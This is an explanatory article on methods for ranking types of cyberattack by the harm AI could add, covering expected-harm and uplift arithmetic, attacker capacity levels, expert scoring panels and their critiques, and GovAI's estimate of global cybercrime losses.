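# Ranking types of cyberattack by the harm AI could add

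## What is being ranked: attack types, expected harm and the part AI adds

Ranking cyberattacks by the harm AI could add is a way to decide which kinds of attack to study first. Researchers list attack types, such as phishing or ransomware, estimate how much damage each does or might do in a year, estimate how much AI would change that figure, and then rank the types. AI developers can use the ranking to decide which abilities to test for before they release a model, and defenders and lawmakers can use it to decide where money and rules would help most. Most of the numerical studies date from 2025 and 2026, and they disagree about which types rank highest, partly because they measure different things.

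Attack types have to be prioritised because there are far more cases than people who could study them. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) combined short lists of attackers, targets and methods into 560 cases. Their organisation, SaferAI, which builds numerical models of AI risk, approached 43 cybersecurity experts for a study of just one case, and nine accepted. Tests also cover some attack types better than others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 cyber benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for measuring AI) and found none for social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access. Safeguards need to be selective too, because the ability to find software flaws helps defenders repair them as well as attackers exploit them, and a developer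 that blocked every request related to security would hinder both groups.

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to hand over passwords or money, or to open a harmful file. In business email fraud, also called business email compromise, the attacker poses as an executive or a supplier and gets an employee to send a payment to the wrong account. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attacker demands money for the key, often while threatening to publish stolen copies. A denial-of-service attack makes a website or network unusable through what the National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) calls "mass bombardment" with requests or data. Data theft means copying confidential records for sale, extortion or espionage. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each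 one. Sabotage of infrastructure means disrupting a power grid, a waterworks or a factory through the computers that control its machinery.

These types overlap. Phishing is often the first step in a ransomware attack, and a worm can carry ransomware. If an analyst lists both phishing and ransomware, they have to decide where to count the loss when one leads to the other, to avoid counting it twice. This is one reason to use attack scenarios, which combine an attack type with a particular kind of attacker and target, such as ransomware from a criminal group against a small company.

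### Expected harm, baseline harm and added harm

The common measure is expected harm, the damage per year averaged over everything that might happen:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to each route by which an attack can do harm and adds up the results. For a rare catastrophe, the first two terms reduce to a single yearly probability. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the example of an attack that is 20% likely in a year and would cost $10 billion. Its expected harm is $2 billion a year, although the actual loss in any year would be either zero or $10 billion.

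GovAI and SaferAI both measure harm in dollars, which makes attack types easy to compare but omits some kinds of harm. Halstead and Righetti exclude political and military consequences. They cite Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, as a case where the economic damage was fairly small but the geopolitical effect may have been important. A ranking in dollars may also place espionage lower than a government would.

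Baseline harm is the expected harm of an attack type when attackers get no significant help from AI, or none beyond what today's AI gives them. Murray and colleagues assume in their baseline that attackers have no AI or gain a negligible benefit from it. Halstead and Righetti assume no further improvement in AI, so their baseline includes whatever attackers already gained from the models of 2025. The two groups' figures for AI's contribution are therefore not directly comparable, even where both are in dollars per year.

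Added harm, which many authors call marginal risk, is expected harm with AI minus baseline harm. Uplift is the improvement that AI gives an attacker, often stated as a multiple of the baseline. Where the multiple applies to expected harm as a whole, the two are easy to convert:

added harm = baseline harm × (uplift − 1)

Defenders use AI too, so the harm it adds could in principle be negative. Halstead and Righetti assume no benefit to defence in their formula, because they consider AI's net effect on the balance between attack and defence uncertain and hard to model. Their result is therefore an estimate of what attackers would gain if AI did not help defenders.

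### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, and they show how much depends on which of these measures an analyst ranks by.

| Attack type | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Baseline harm | Uplift | Harm with AI | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing fraud | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $20,000 | $20M | ×4 | $80M | $60M |
| Ransomware | 10,000 | 5% | $400,000 | $200M | ×1.5 | $300M | $100M |
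| Worm | one possible event | 1% | $10B | $100M | ×3 | $300M | $200M |

Ransomware ranks first by baseline harm, at $200 million a year. Phishing fraud ranks first by uplift, because AI quadruples it. The worm ranks first by added harm, because AI raises the yearly chance of this $10 billion attack from 1% to 3%, which adds $200 million a year in expected harm.

An insurer covering next year's losses would look mainly at current expected harm. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, added harm is the relevant column, because it measures what the model would change. Uplift alone is a poor guide to priority. Phishing fraud has the largest multiple here but the smallest added harm, because its expected harm was so low to begin with.

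The worm's rank is also the least reliable of the three. It depends on two small probabilities that nobody could check against experience, since even at 3% a year about 97 years in 100 would pass without such a worm. If AI raised the chance to 1.5% instead of 3%, the added harm would be $50 million and the worm would drop from first place to last. An analyst could test the phishing figures within months, because they describe a thousand successful frauds a year.

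### Four ways for AI to raise the total

A fourfold increase in phishing fraud could come about in several ways, which the arithmetic above does not distinguish. Attackers might send four times as many messages. They might send the same number but fool four times as many recipients. Each successful fraud might bring in $80,000 because AI helped attackers pick richer victims. Or people who previously could not have run such a fraud might start doing so.

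Murray and colleagues split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes per year. They call it "volume uplift" when AI increases the number of attacks, "efficacy uplift" when it raises the chance of success, and "target uplift" when it lets attackers reach larger, more valuable or better-defended victims. These gains multiply, so if AI raised the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the success rate and the damage per success by 50% each, expected harm would grow about fivefold (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1).

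Growth in the number of people able to attack is the easiest of the four to overlook. An influx of novices can lower the average success rate while raising total harm, so an analyst who looked only at success rates would draw the wrong conclusion. In an earlier study by RAND, an American research institute, people who attempted hacking tasks with AI assistance generally struggled, and their gain from it was statistically insignificant. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later compared humans with AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves. They concluded that AI as of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise.

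### Who attacks: the scale of operational capacity

Whether AI matters to an attacker depends on what that attacker could already do. Most of the studies describe this with a five-step scale of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which RAND published in 2024 in a report on protecting AI models from theft. The table summarizes the definition of each level. Its last column gives the rough numbers of actors that Halstead and Righetti drew from a small survey, with each state counted as one actor.

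| Level | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies | 100–1,000 |
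| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | About 5 |

Strictly speaking, the scale grades operations rather than people. Each level includes the capacities of those below it, and a state that can mount an OC5 operation also runs cheaper ones every week. OC3 is unusual because RAND also includes insiders there, such as disgruntled employees, who have comparatively little money or skill but already have access to sensitive systems. RAND calls the single scale a simplification, since attackers differ in funding, expertise, staff and infrastructure.

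The budgets rise steeply from level to level while the number of actors falls. If AI let an OC2 hacker carry out a task that now takes an OC4 operation, the pool of possible attackers would grow from a few dozen states to tens of thousands of individuals. Most of these individuals might never try, so Halstead and Righetti estimate willingness separately from capability, but even a small fraction of them could outnumber the states. A ranking of attack types that ignored attackers would miss this effect.

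### Attacks as chains of steps

The chance of success in the formula depends on the steps in the attack. To extort money with ransomware, an attacker has to get into a network, find the valuable machines, gain permission to alter them and run the encryption, and a failure at any of these steps can end the attack. If every step is necessary, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps worked.

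In another invented case, an attack has five steps, four of which succeed 90% of the time and one 10% of the time. The whole attack succeeds in about 6.6% of attempts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). If AI makes one of the easy steps certain, the figure rises to 7.3%. If AI instead raises the hard step from 10% to 50%, it rises to 33%. The hard step is the bottleneck, the step whose cost or difficulty most limits who can carry out the attack or how often. How much harm an AI system adds can therefore depend more on whether it helps with the bottleneck than on how many of the other steps it does well.

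Some steps in an attack can be done in more than one way, so the attacker loses less when defenders block one of them. For example, an attacker may get into a network through either a phishing message or a software flaw. Anterola and colleagues compute the chance that at least one works as 1 minus the chance that both fail. If the message has a 20% chance of working, the flaw has a 10% chance, and the two are independent, the combined chance is 28%.

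For the names of the steps, most analysts borrow from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit organisation MITRE maintains. Its largest units are tactics, the goals an attacker pursues along the way. The version that Murray and colleagues used had 14:

- Before the attack: reconnaissance (gathering information) and resource development (setting up the means to attack).
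- Getting in and staying in: initial access, execution of malicious code, persistence (keeping a foothold), privilege escalation (gaining higher permissions) and defence evasion.
- Working through the network: credential access (stealing account names and passwords), discovery (learning the layout), lateral movement from machine to machine, and collection of the data of interest.
- Reaching the goal: command and control of the compromised machines, exfiltration (taking data out) and impact, which covers the manipulation, interruption or destruction of systems and data.

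The grouping into four is only for convenience. MITRE's list now has 15 entries because MITRE split defence evasion into stealth and defence impairment in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Earlier studies use the list of 14.

Real attacks do not follow the list in order. Murray and colleagues point out that an attacker may use one tactic several times and leave another out. Their calculation, which they call a first-order approximation, treats each included tactic as either a success or a failure and requires all of them to succeed. It therefore does not account for partial success, such as stealing half the files.

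### Why the numbers need expert judgement

Past data can supply some of these figures, mainly for common crimes in the baseline, but not the rest. There are no records of attacks made with AI systems that do not exist yet, and the most damaging worms have been so rare that past counts are almost no help in estimating the chance of one next year. The public record is also incomplete. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an analyst who relied on detected operations would systematically underestimate advanced attacks.

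Researchers fill the gap with expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical judgements, with their uncertainty, from people who know a subject. In a Delphi study, the experts make estimates, see or discuss one another's reasons, and then estimate again. The results are still opinion, and Halstead and Righetti say they have low confidence in their own figures. They defend the exercise by arguing that the main alternative, qualitative judgement, is also open to bias, and that numbers at least let two people who disagree see which step of the argument they disagree about.

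## Expert panels that scored AI-assisted crimes and attacks, 2020–2026

Before the dollar estimates of 2025 and 2026, rankings came from panels of experts who scored each item on a few criteria, and the organisers combined the scores. A workshop at University College London (UCL) did this in 2019 for AI-assisted crimes of every sort, and a survey published in 2021 did it for the individual skills that AI gives someone attacking an organisation. In 2025 a much larger panel ranked broad categories of AI risk, giving probabilities for different levels of harm. None of the three ranked types of cyberattack, so their results are only indirect evidence of how much harm AI could add to each type.

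### The UCL workshop

In February 2019, UCL researchers and the university's Dawes Centre for Future Crime invited 31 people to a two-day workshop on crimes that AI might make possible or worse over the next 15 years. Fourteen were academics, ten came from the public sector (including the police, the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre), and seven worked for companies. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) presents the workshop's ranking. The crimes ranged widely, from phishing to art forgery and small burglar robots, so cyberattacks made up only part of the list.

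The organisers had collected examples beforehand from research, news reports and even fiction. At the workshop they gave a briefing on each theme, and groups of four to six people with mixed backgrounds then rated the crimes on four criteria:

- Harm: the damage to victims or society, assuming that the crime succeeds.
- Criminal profit: how far the crime achieves the criminal's aim, which may be money, terror or a ruined reputation.
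- Achievability: how feasible the crime is, given the technology, data and engineering it needs.
- Difficulty of defeat: how hard it is to prevent the crime, detect it or make it unprofitable.

Each group had a separate grid for each criterion, with 16 squares in seven columns that held 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 crimes. The group arranged sticky notes on the grid from least bad on the left to worst on the right. This is a simplified form of q-sorting, a technique that forces ratings into a rough bell curve. A group can't rate everything as severe, because only one crime fits in the worst column, and it doesn't have to spend long on small differences in the middle. Caldwell and colleagues then scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the scores across groups, and rescaled each criterion to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of one.

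They combined the four criteria with this rule:

score = min(a + d, h + p)

Here a is achievability, d is difficulty of defeat, h is harm and p is profit. The sum a + d stands for how likely the crime is to succeed, and h + p stands for its impact. The crime's score is the smaller of the two sums. The numbers below are invented, but they fit what the delegates thought of two of the crimes.

| Crime | a | d | h | p | a + d | h + p | Score |
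|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Market manipulation | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | −0.8 | 3.5 | −0.8 |

If the organisers had added all four numbers, market manipulation would have scored slightly higher than phishing, at 2.7 against 2.5, but under their rule phishing ranks well above it. The rule favours crimes that are above average in both likelihood and impact, and a very high value on one can't make up for a low value on the other. Even if the harm from market manipulation were far greater, its score would stay at −0.8, whereas its expected harm would rise in proportion to the damage. The UCL rule therefore tends to place rare catastrophes lower than a ranking by expected harm would.

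Within each sum, though, a high value can make up for a lower one. Large-scale blackmail reached the top group with only average harm, because the delegates thought it would be very profitable. The table gives their views on all six crimes in that group.

| Top group | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Difficulty of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation by fake audio or video | High | High, but the lowest of its four ratings | High | High |
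| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Tailored phishing | Slightly above average | High | High | High |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | High | Lower | High |
| Large-scale blackmail | Average | High | Fairly low | High |
| AI-written fake news | Above average | Below average | Above average | Above average |

Impersonation came first overall. Art forgery came last, and the rest of the bottom group was burglar robots, AI-assisted stalking, fake reviews, evading AI detection and exploiting biases in algorithms. Stalking ranked low because it targets one person at a time, and the delegates worried most about crimes that can reach many victims at once.

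The middle group contained eight crimes, including "learning-based cyber attacks", which are both tailored to their targets and launched on a massive scale. The delegates considered these harmful and profitable but were less sure that anyone could carry them out.

Caldwell and colleagues describe 20 separate crimes across the three groups, so 20 is the better total. They give it as 18 in both the abstract and their account of the analysis, without explaining why. Help Net Security's *Ways AI could be used to facilitate crime* and a guest blog post by UCL's Florence Greatrix (*AI enabled future crime*) both give 20.

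They did warn readers about other weaknesses. Some of the crimes were much more specific than others, participants could interpret "profit" and "harm" differently, and the organisers had no firm basis for weighting the criteria. The delegates were also influenced by news that broke during the workshop about a text generator that its creators thought might be too dangerous to release, which strengthened the case that AI-written fake news was achievable.

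Another problem for ranking by added harm is that the delegates rated AI-assisted phishing as a whole and did not subtract the phishing that would happen anyway. A high score could therefore reflect a large baseline as much as a large contribution from AI.

The ranking is also a poor guide to where money would help. The formula ranks a crime higher if it is hard to stop, but Caldwell and colleagues suggest the most promising targets for intervention are crimes that are very harmful and relatively easy to defeat.

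### A survey of what AI can do for attackers

Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2021), in *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, looked only at attacks on companies, public agencies and other organisations. They ranked "offensive AI capabilities", which are things AI can do for an attacker, such as guessing passwords or imitating a colleague's voice. They identified these capabilities by reviewing the research literature on each of the 14 ATT&CK tactics.

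In the journal version, Mirsky and colleagues (2023) list 33 capabilities, but their ranking has 32. The ranking merges two ways of evading intrusion detectors, leaves out record tampering and campaign planning, and adds information sharing and web domain generation.

The panel had 22 experts in both AI and cybersecurity. Half worked at universities and half at companies or government agencies. They answered 204 questions, and they rated each capability from 1 to 7 on four aspects with nearly the same names as UCL's. Profit here meant the attacker's gain from using AI over other methods, which is closer to uplift than anything in the UCL exercise. Defeatability ran in the opposite direction from UCL's scale, so that 7 meant easy to defeat. Mirsky and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and combined them as follows:

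threat = harm × ½ (profit + achievability) ÷ defeatability

Mirsky and colleagues average profit and achievability to represent the attacker's motivation. They divide motivation by defeatability to get what they call risk, then multiply risk by harm to get the threat score. For example, a capability that scored 0.8 for harm, 0.8 for profit, 0.7 for achievability and 0.4 for defeatability would have a motivation of 0.75, a risk of about 1.9 and a threat score of 1.5. They treat any threat score above 1 as a significant threat, and 23 of the 32 capabilities scored above 1.

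Impersonation came first, as it had at UCL, followed by spear phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person), theft of AI models, and biometric spoofing (fooling fingerprint or face recognition). Finding software vulnerabilities came 12th. Propagation, the spread from machine to machine inside a network, came 27th, although it is the capability closest to what makes a worm dangerous. Covert scanning of networks and searching cached data for passwords came last.

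Academic and industry experts both ranked impersonation second, but their top tens shared only two other capabilities, spear phishing and model theft. Industry experts ranked reverse engineering first. It involves working out how a program functions from its compiled form, and can expose trade secrets. Academics ranked biometric spoofing first, but it was not in industry's top ten, perhaps because few organisations rely on biometric security. Industry experts ranked vulnerability detection ninth, and it was not in the academics' top ten.

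Academics also generally gave higher threat scores. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that people in industry think more about present attacks and academics more about future ones. But with only 11 people in each group, a few unusual answers could move a capability several places in the ranking. Mirsky and colleagues put their margin of error at about 20%, but that assumes a random sample of experts, and they surveyed specialists who agreed to take part.

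Even a perfectly reliable ranking of capabilities would not give a ranking of attacks, because the same capability can serve attacks that differ enormously in damage. Impersonation, for example, can serve business email fraud, espionage or the first step of a ransomware attack. Ransomware itself is not on the list because it requires several capabilities in sequence. To rank attacks, an analyst would need to know which capabilities each attack depends on and whether AI helps with the one that most limits attackers.

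### Which judgements have held up

Both panels gave their ratings before general-purpose language models were in wide use, and their rankings are now mainly of historical interest. Their concern about impersonation and personalised deception has held up well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) counts fraud with deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video of a person) among the harms that already affect people daily. The panels were also right to expect attacks on a larger scale. *AI crime* (Maras, 2026) describes criminals using AI to work more efficiently, reach more victims and enter illicit markets previously closed to them. Neither source measures losses, so they support the direction of the forecasts but not the exact order of the rankings.

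The panels were less successful at judging how much of an attack AI could carry out by itself. Mirsky and colleagues expected that for the next few years AI would help mainly at the start of an attack, with reconnaissance and preparation, and at the very end, for example in falsifying records. They reasoned that an attacker would have to train a model for a network the attacker had not seen, and that large models running inside the network would be easy to notice. They therefore thought attackers were unlikely to have bots soon that could handle a varied, complex network on their own.

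General-purpose language models weakened this argument because they are already trained and can run outside the victim's network. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), a paper on using language models in authorised test attacks, revisited the Mirsky survey and cited research prototypes that could handle privilege escalation and lateral movement, two of the middle steps. Sperisen and colleagues' findings on AI agents are also evidence against the argument.

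This affects the rankings because both formulas include achievability. UCL's delegates rated learning-based cyberattacks lower mainly because they doubted that such attacks were feasible. If the delegates rated these attacks again without that doubt, the min rule would no longer limit the score, and the attacks could move into the top group. Propagation's low place in the Mirsky survey is out of date for similar reasons, so it is weak evidence against giving worms a high priority today.

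The UCL workshop looked ahead to about 2034, so it is too early to say whether it ranked the use of driverless vehicles as weapons too high.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. The panel considered 24 AI risks, including discrimination, environmental damage, job losses and misuse, but experts estimated severity only for risks they had relevant knowledge of.

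For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, rather than choosing a single score. An expert who expected moderate damage but feared a disaster could therefore express both. The scale covered ten areas of harm, two of which appear here.

| Level | Financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Under $10,000 | At most minor injuries |
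| 2. Minor | $10,000–$1 million | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
| 3. Substantial | $1 million–$100 million | 1–99 casualties |
| 4. Severe | $100 million–$10 billion | Up to 1 million deaths |
| 5. Catastrophic | $100 billion–$10 trillion or more | Over 1 million deaths |

One of the 24 risks was "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". Its mean severity was 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-rated risks. On average, the experts gave it a 21.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments took no additional measures (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%). If they took practical, cost-effective measures, the average fell to 12%. All the participants also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, and 26.8% picked this one, more than picked any other.

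These figures can't be used to rank attack types. The category includes malware, autonomous weapons, and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for separate estimates. One expert might have reached 21% by thinking about an engineered pandemic and another by thinking about a failed power grid. Most phishing and impersonation would belong in a separate category for fraud and scams, and the "dangerous capabilities" category also includes AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues chose such broad categories because finer ones would have made an already long survey unmanageable.

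There are also reasons to doubt the 21% itself. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and many had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. They describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

An expert could have chosen "catastrophic" because of deaths or the collapse of democracy, with no particular sum in mind, so multiplying 21% by $100 billion does not show an expected loss of at least $21 billion. The levels also don't match well across areas of harm. The upper limit of level 4 is 1 million deaths or $10 billion, which would make one death equivalent to only $10,000.

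### The case against doing arithmetic with scores

Scales such as 1 to 5 or −3 to +3 are ordinal, meaning the numbers show the order of items but not the distances between them. In the severity scale above, each of the first four levels covers losses about a hundred times as large as the level before, but averaging the levels treats every step as equal.

Suppose one risk is certain to cause a $10 million loss (level 3), while another has a 50% chance of causing almost no loss (level 1) and a 50% chance of causing a $100 billion loss (level 5). Both have a mean severity of 3, but the second risk's expected loss is $50 billion, which is 5,000 times that of the first.

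The same problem affects the actual results of the Delphi study. False information had a mean severity of 3.44, close to the 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks, but experts gave it a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm, compared with 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Readers can see this difference because Saeri and colleagues collected probabilities for each severity level. The UCL workshop and the Mirsky survey collected only ranks and scores, so nobody can recover this information from them.

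Formulas that multiply and divide scores have another weakness, since the ranking can depend on where the scale starts, even when the experts' opinions are the same. Two invented capabilities show this with the Mirsky formula. The first is rated 4 for harm, profit and achievability and 2 for defeatability. The second is rated 6 for harm, profit and achievability and 4 for defeatability. On the original 1–7 scale, the second is the greater threat, at 9 against 8. After conversion to the 0–1 scale, the first is greater, at 1.5 against about 1.4.

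The best-known criticism of this kind is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a table of frequency against severity in which each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. Cox showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

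A risk matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order. For example, frequency and severity might each be measured from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counted as high. A hazard with a frequency of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is then rated medium, because one of its two values is high, while a hazard with values of 0.4 and 0.35 is rated low. But multiplying frequency by severity gives 0.065 for the medium hazard and 0.14 for the low one.

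Cox found that such errors are worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. In that case a matrix can be "worse than useless", because its users would do better choosing at random. Cyberattacks may well follow this pattern, since ordinary phishing is constant and each loss is usually small, while highly destructive worms are very rare. Neither the UCL workshop nor the Mirsky survey used a matrix, so Cox's exact results don't apply to them, but they share the problem of treating categories as quantities.

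Better labels can reduce the confusion. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total, using matrices modelled on the British government's National Risk Register. Each step on the register's likelihood scale represents a fivefold increase, but the 2017 edition numbered the steps evenly. Participants understood the matrix better when the labels increased at the same rate as the risks, as in 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. To use such labels, organisers must know roughly how large each step is, which the UCL and Mirsky panels never established.

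### Why people still use scores

Scoring takes little time and effort. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner who acknowledges Cox's criticisms, argues that risk matrices can be very effective for getting timely results from a workshop and presenting them. The UCL organisers ranked 20 crimes in two days with 31 people, whereas SaferAI, which asks for estimates in dollars and probabilities, needed a whole study for one case.

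By using scores, a panel can also consider harms that are hard to price, such as a general loss of trust in video evidence. A forced grid like UCL's also avoids "centering bias", a common fault of rating scales in which people keep away from the ends, because the groups had to put something at each end. A review of risk matrices in the oil industry, reported in JPT, lists this bias among their known deficiencies.

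Another advantage of scoring is that it can reveal disagreement early. The gap between industry and academia over biometric spoofing is useful to anyone planning research, whatever the merits of the threat formula, because the two sides could settle it by checking how many organisations depend on fingerprints or face recognition. The UCL exercise was less useful in this respect, because Caldwell and colleagues published the spread between groups but had too little data to analyse it in detail.

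The objection to arithmetic is also weaker at the top and bottom of a ranking than in the middle. UCL's delegates rated impersonation high on all four criteria, so it would stay near the top under most reasonable ways of combining them. They rated forgery low on both harm and the chance of success, so it would stay near the bottom. The rank of a crime with mixed ratings, such as market manipulation, depends heavily on the formula. Worms and attacks on infrastructure are likely to have mixed ratings too, since they combine great potential damage with a low or uncertain chance of success. A panel can use scores to discard weak candidates, but to compare a rare disaster with a common fraud it needs estimates of how often each happens and how much harm it does.

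## Ranking by present losses: GovAI's estimate of what cybercrime costs

The simplest way to rank attack types is by how much they already cost. This needs no forecast of what AI will do. It also makes sense when nobody knows which attacks AI will help most, because if AI raised the harm from every type by the same percentage, the largest present losses would grow by the most dollars. The ranking goes wrong if AI increases harm much more for some types than for others, or if the loss figures are wrong.

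GovAI's *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate is meant as a baseline to help AI developers judge how much harm a model might add.

### Why published totals differ so much

Lukosiute and colleagues compared 27 estimates and found that published totals ran from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. Only seven of the estimates came directly from the original sources. The researchers worked out rough figures for the other 20 from narrower data, such as a national survey or payments into criminals' cryptocurrency wallets.

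Some of the best-known totals come from security companies, which get publicity from large numbers. One of them, eSentire, put the cost for 2024 at $9.5 trillion, roughly 9% of the world's economic output, without publishing a method. Claims of this size still appear in headlines such as Amir's *Cybercrime is costing the world trillions every year* (2026) and Fox's *Cybercrime Is The World's Third-Largest Economy* (2026).

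Estimates of total losses also depend on which victims are counted. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* gives an average cost of $4.99 million per breach. The British government's 2025 survey of businesses found an average of £8,260, or about $10,600, for the worst incident among firms that suffered some material effect. IBM's figure is about 470 times as large. Part of the gap is probably real, because IBM looks only at data breaches and includes lost business, while the British survey took a random sample of firms of all sizes. But applying IBM's average to every firm that suffers an attack would produce a total that is far too high.

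In 2018, RAND researchers took a different approach, using three economic models that gave total costs of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two add up what attackers could destroy or steal, without accounting for how likely an attack is. The second counts every asset as exposed, including assets such as cornfields. The third takes the share of revenue that companies lost in about 900 recorded incidents and applies it to whole industries, as if every company had suffered an incident. Lukosiute and colleagues treat all three results as theoretical maximums, and point out that $22.5 trillion would be about 22% of world GDP.

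### What GovAI counts

Following the National Academies, Lukosiute and colleagues distinguish cyber-dependent crimes, which target computers and data, from cyber-assisted crimes, which are older crimes, such as fraud, committed with the help of technology. They count both because police forces are very worried about AI-assisted fraud and have already seen cases, and because data breaches often hurt people through fraud, since many thieves steal personal details to sell to fraudsters.

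For each crime they count three kinds of cost:

- Direct losses: money that victims pay to criminals or that criminals steal.
- Response costs: investigation, repairs, replacement equipment, legal fees and the like.
- Defence spending: the staff and products that organisations pay for to prevent attacks.

GovAI leaves out what it calls indirect costs because they are harder to measure. These include lost sales, damaged reputations, stolen trade secrets, and deaths or injuries when an attack disrupts a hospital. It also leaves out harm to national security. However, the British average of £8,260 includes some staff time that GovAI's own definitions list as an indirect cost.

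### How the $500 billion adds up

The estimate for businesses starts from the British survey, which covered 2,180 firms. In the previous year 43% had experienced a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered a material effect such as stolen money or lost access to files. Multiplying these shares by £8,260 gives about £568, or $726, per business. The rest is scaling:

$726 × 3 × 1.43 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $180 billion

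The factor of 3 converts the cost of a firm's worst incident into the firm's total cost for the year. The 1.43 million is the number of British businesses with employees, the factor of 1.8 adds the public sector, and the factor of 32 scales the British total to the world by GDP. Lukosiute and colleagues round the result to $200 billion and attribute about $125 billion of it to response costs.

The multiplier of 3 is a guess, as GovAI acknowledges. Firms that reported a breach had about 20 attacks a year on average. If only the worst one cost anything, the total would be about $60 billion, and if all 20 were equally bad, it would be about $1.2 trillion. Fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more staff gave cost data, so one very large company could shift the average.

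For individuals, they use a 2020 survey by Breen and colleagues of about 10,000 American adults. It covered six crimes, including bank and card fraud, extortion and goods that never arrived. Multiplying the share of adults who fell victim to each crime by the average loss gives $49 per adult per year. The scaling is as follows:

$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

Here 1.25 adjusts for inflation, 267 million is the adult population of the United States and 3.8 is the ratio of world to US GDP. Dividing by 0.30 accounts for crimes outside the survey, assuming the six types make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals. This step is shaky because the GovAI report's table of inputs gives the share as 14% for 2024, while the calculation beneath it uses 30%. Using 14% would raise the estimate of individuals' losses to about $440 billion a year and the grand total to about $740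 billion.

Some outside evidence suggests that $200 billion for individuals is not too high. SC Media's *Southeast Asia's cyber-fraud industry expands globally, costing billions* (2026) reports that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime put the cost of Southeast Asia's cyber-fraud industry at $88–114 billion for 2025.

The last component is spending on defence, which three market research firms put at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion worldwide in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion as a rough midpoint and assume that half of it pays for responding to incidents, which the business estimate already includes, leaving $100 billion. They could not check the firms' methods, so this part of the total has the same weakness as the vendors' figures they criticise.

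### The FBI's figures as a lower bound

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims, most of them in the United States. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints and losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Fraud accounted for about 85% of the losses.

Actual losses are certainly higher, mainly because most victims never file a complaint. A former head of IC3 said its complaints represented only 10–12% of American victims in 2016, and Britain's National Crime Agency estimates a reporting rate of about 14% for fraud. IC3 also records mostly the money that victims lost directly, and leaves out defence spending and much of the cost of recovery. Victims get some of the money back, which offsets a small part of this undercount. In 2025 the FBI helped to freeze $679 million, about 3% of the reported total.

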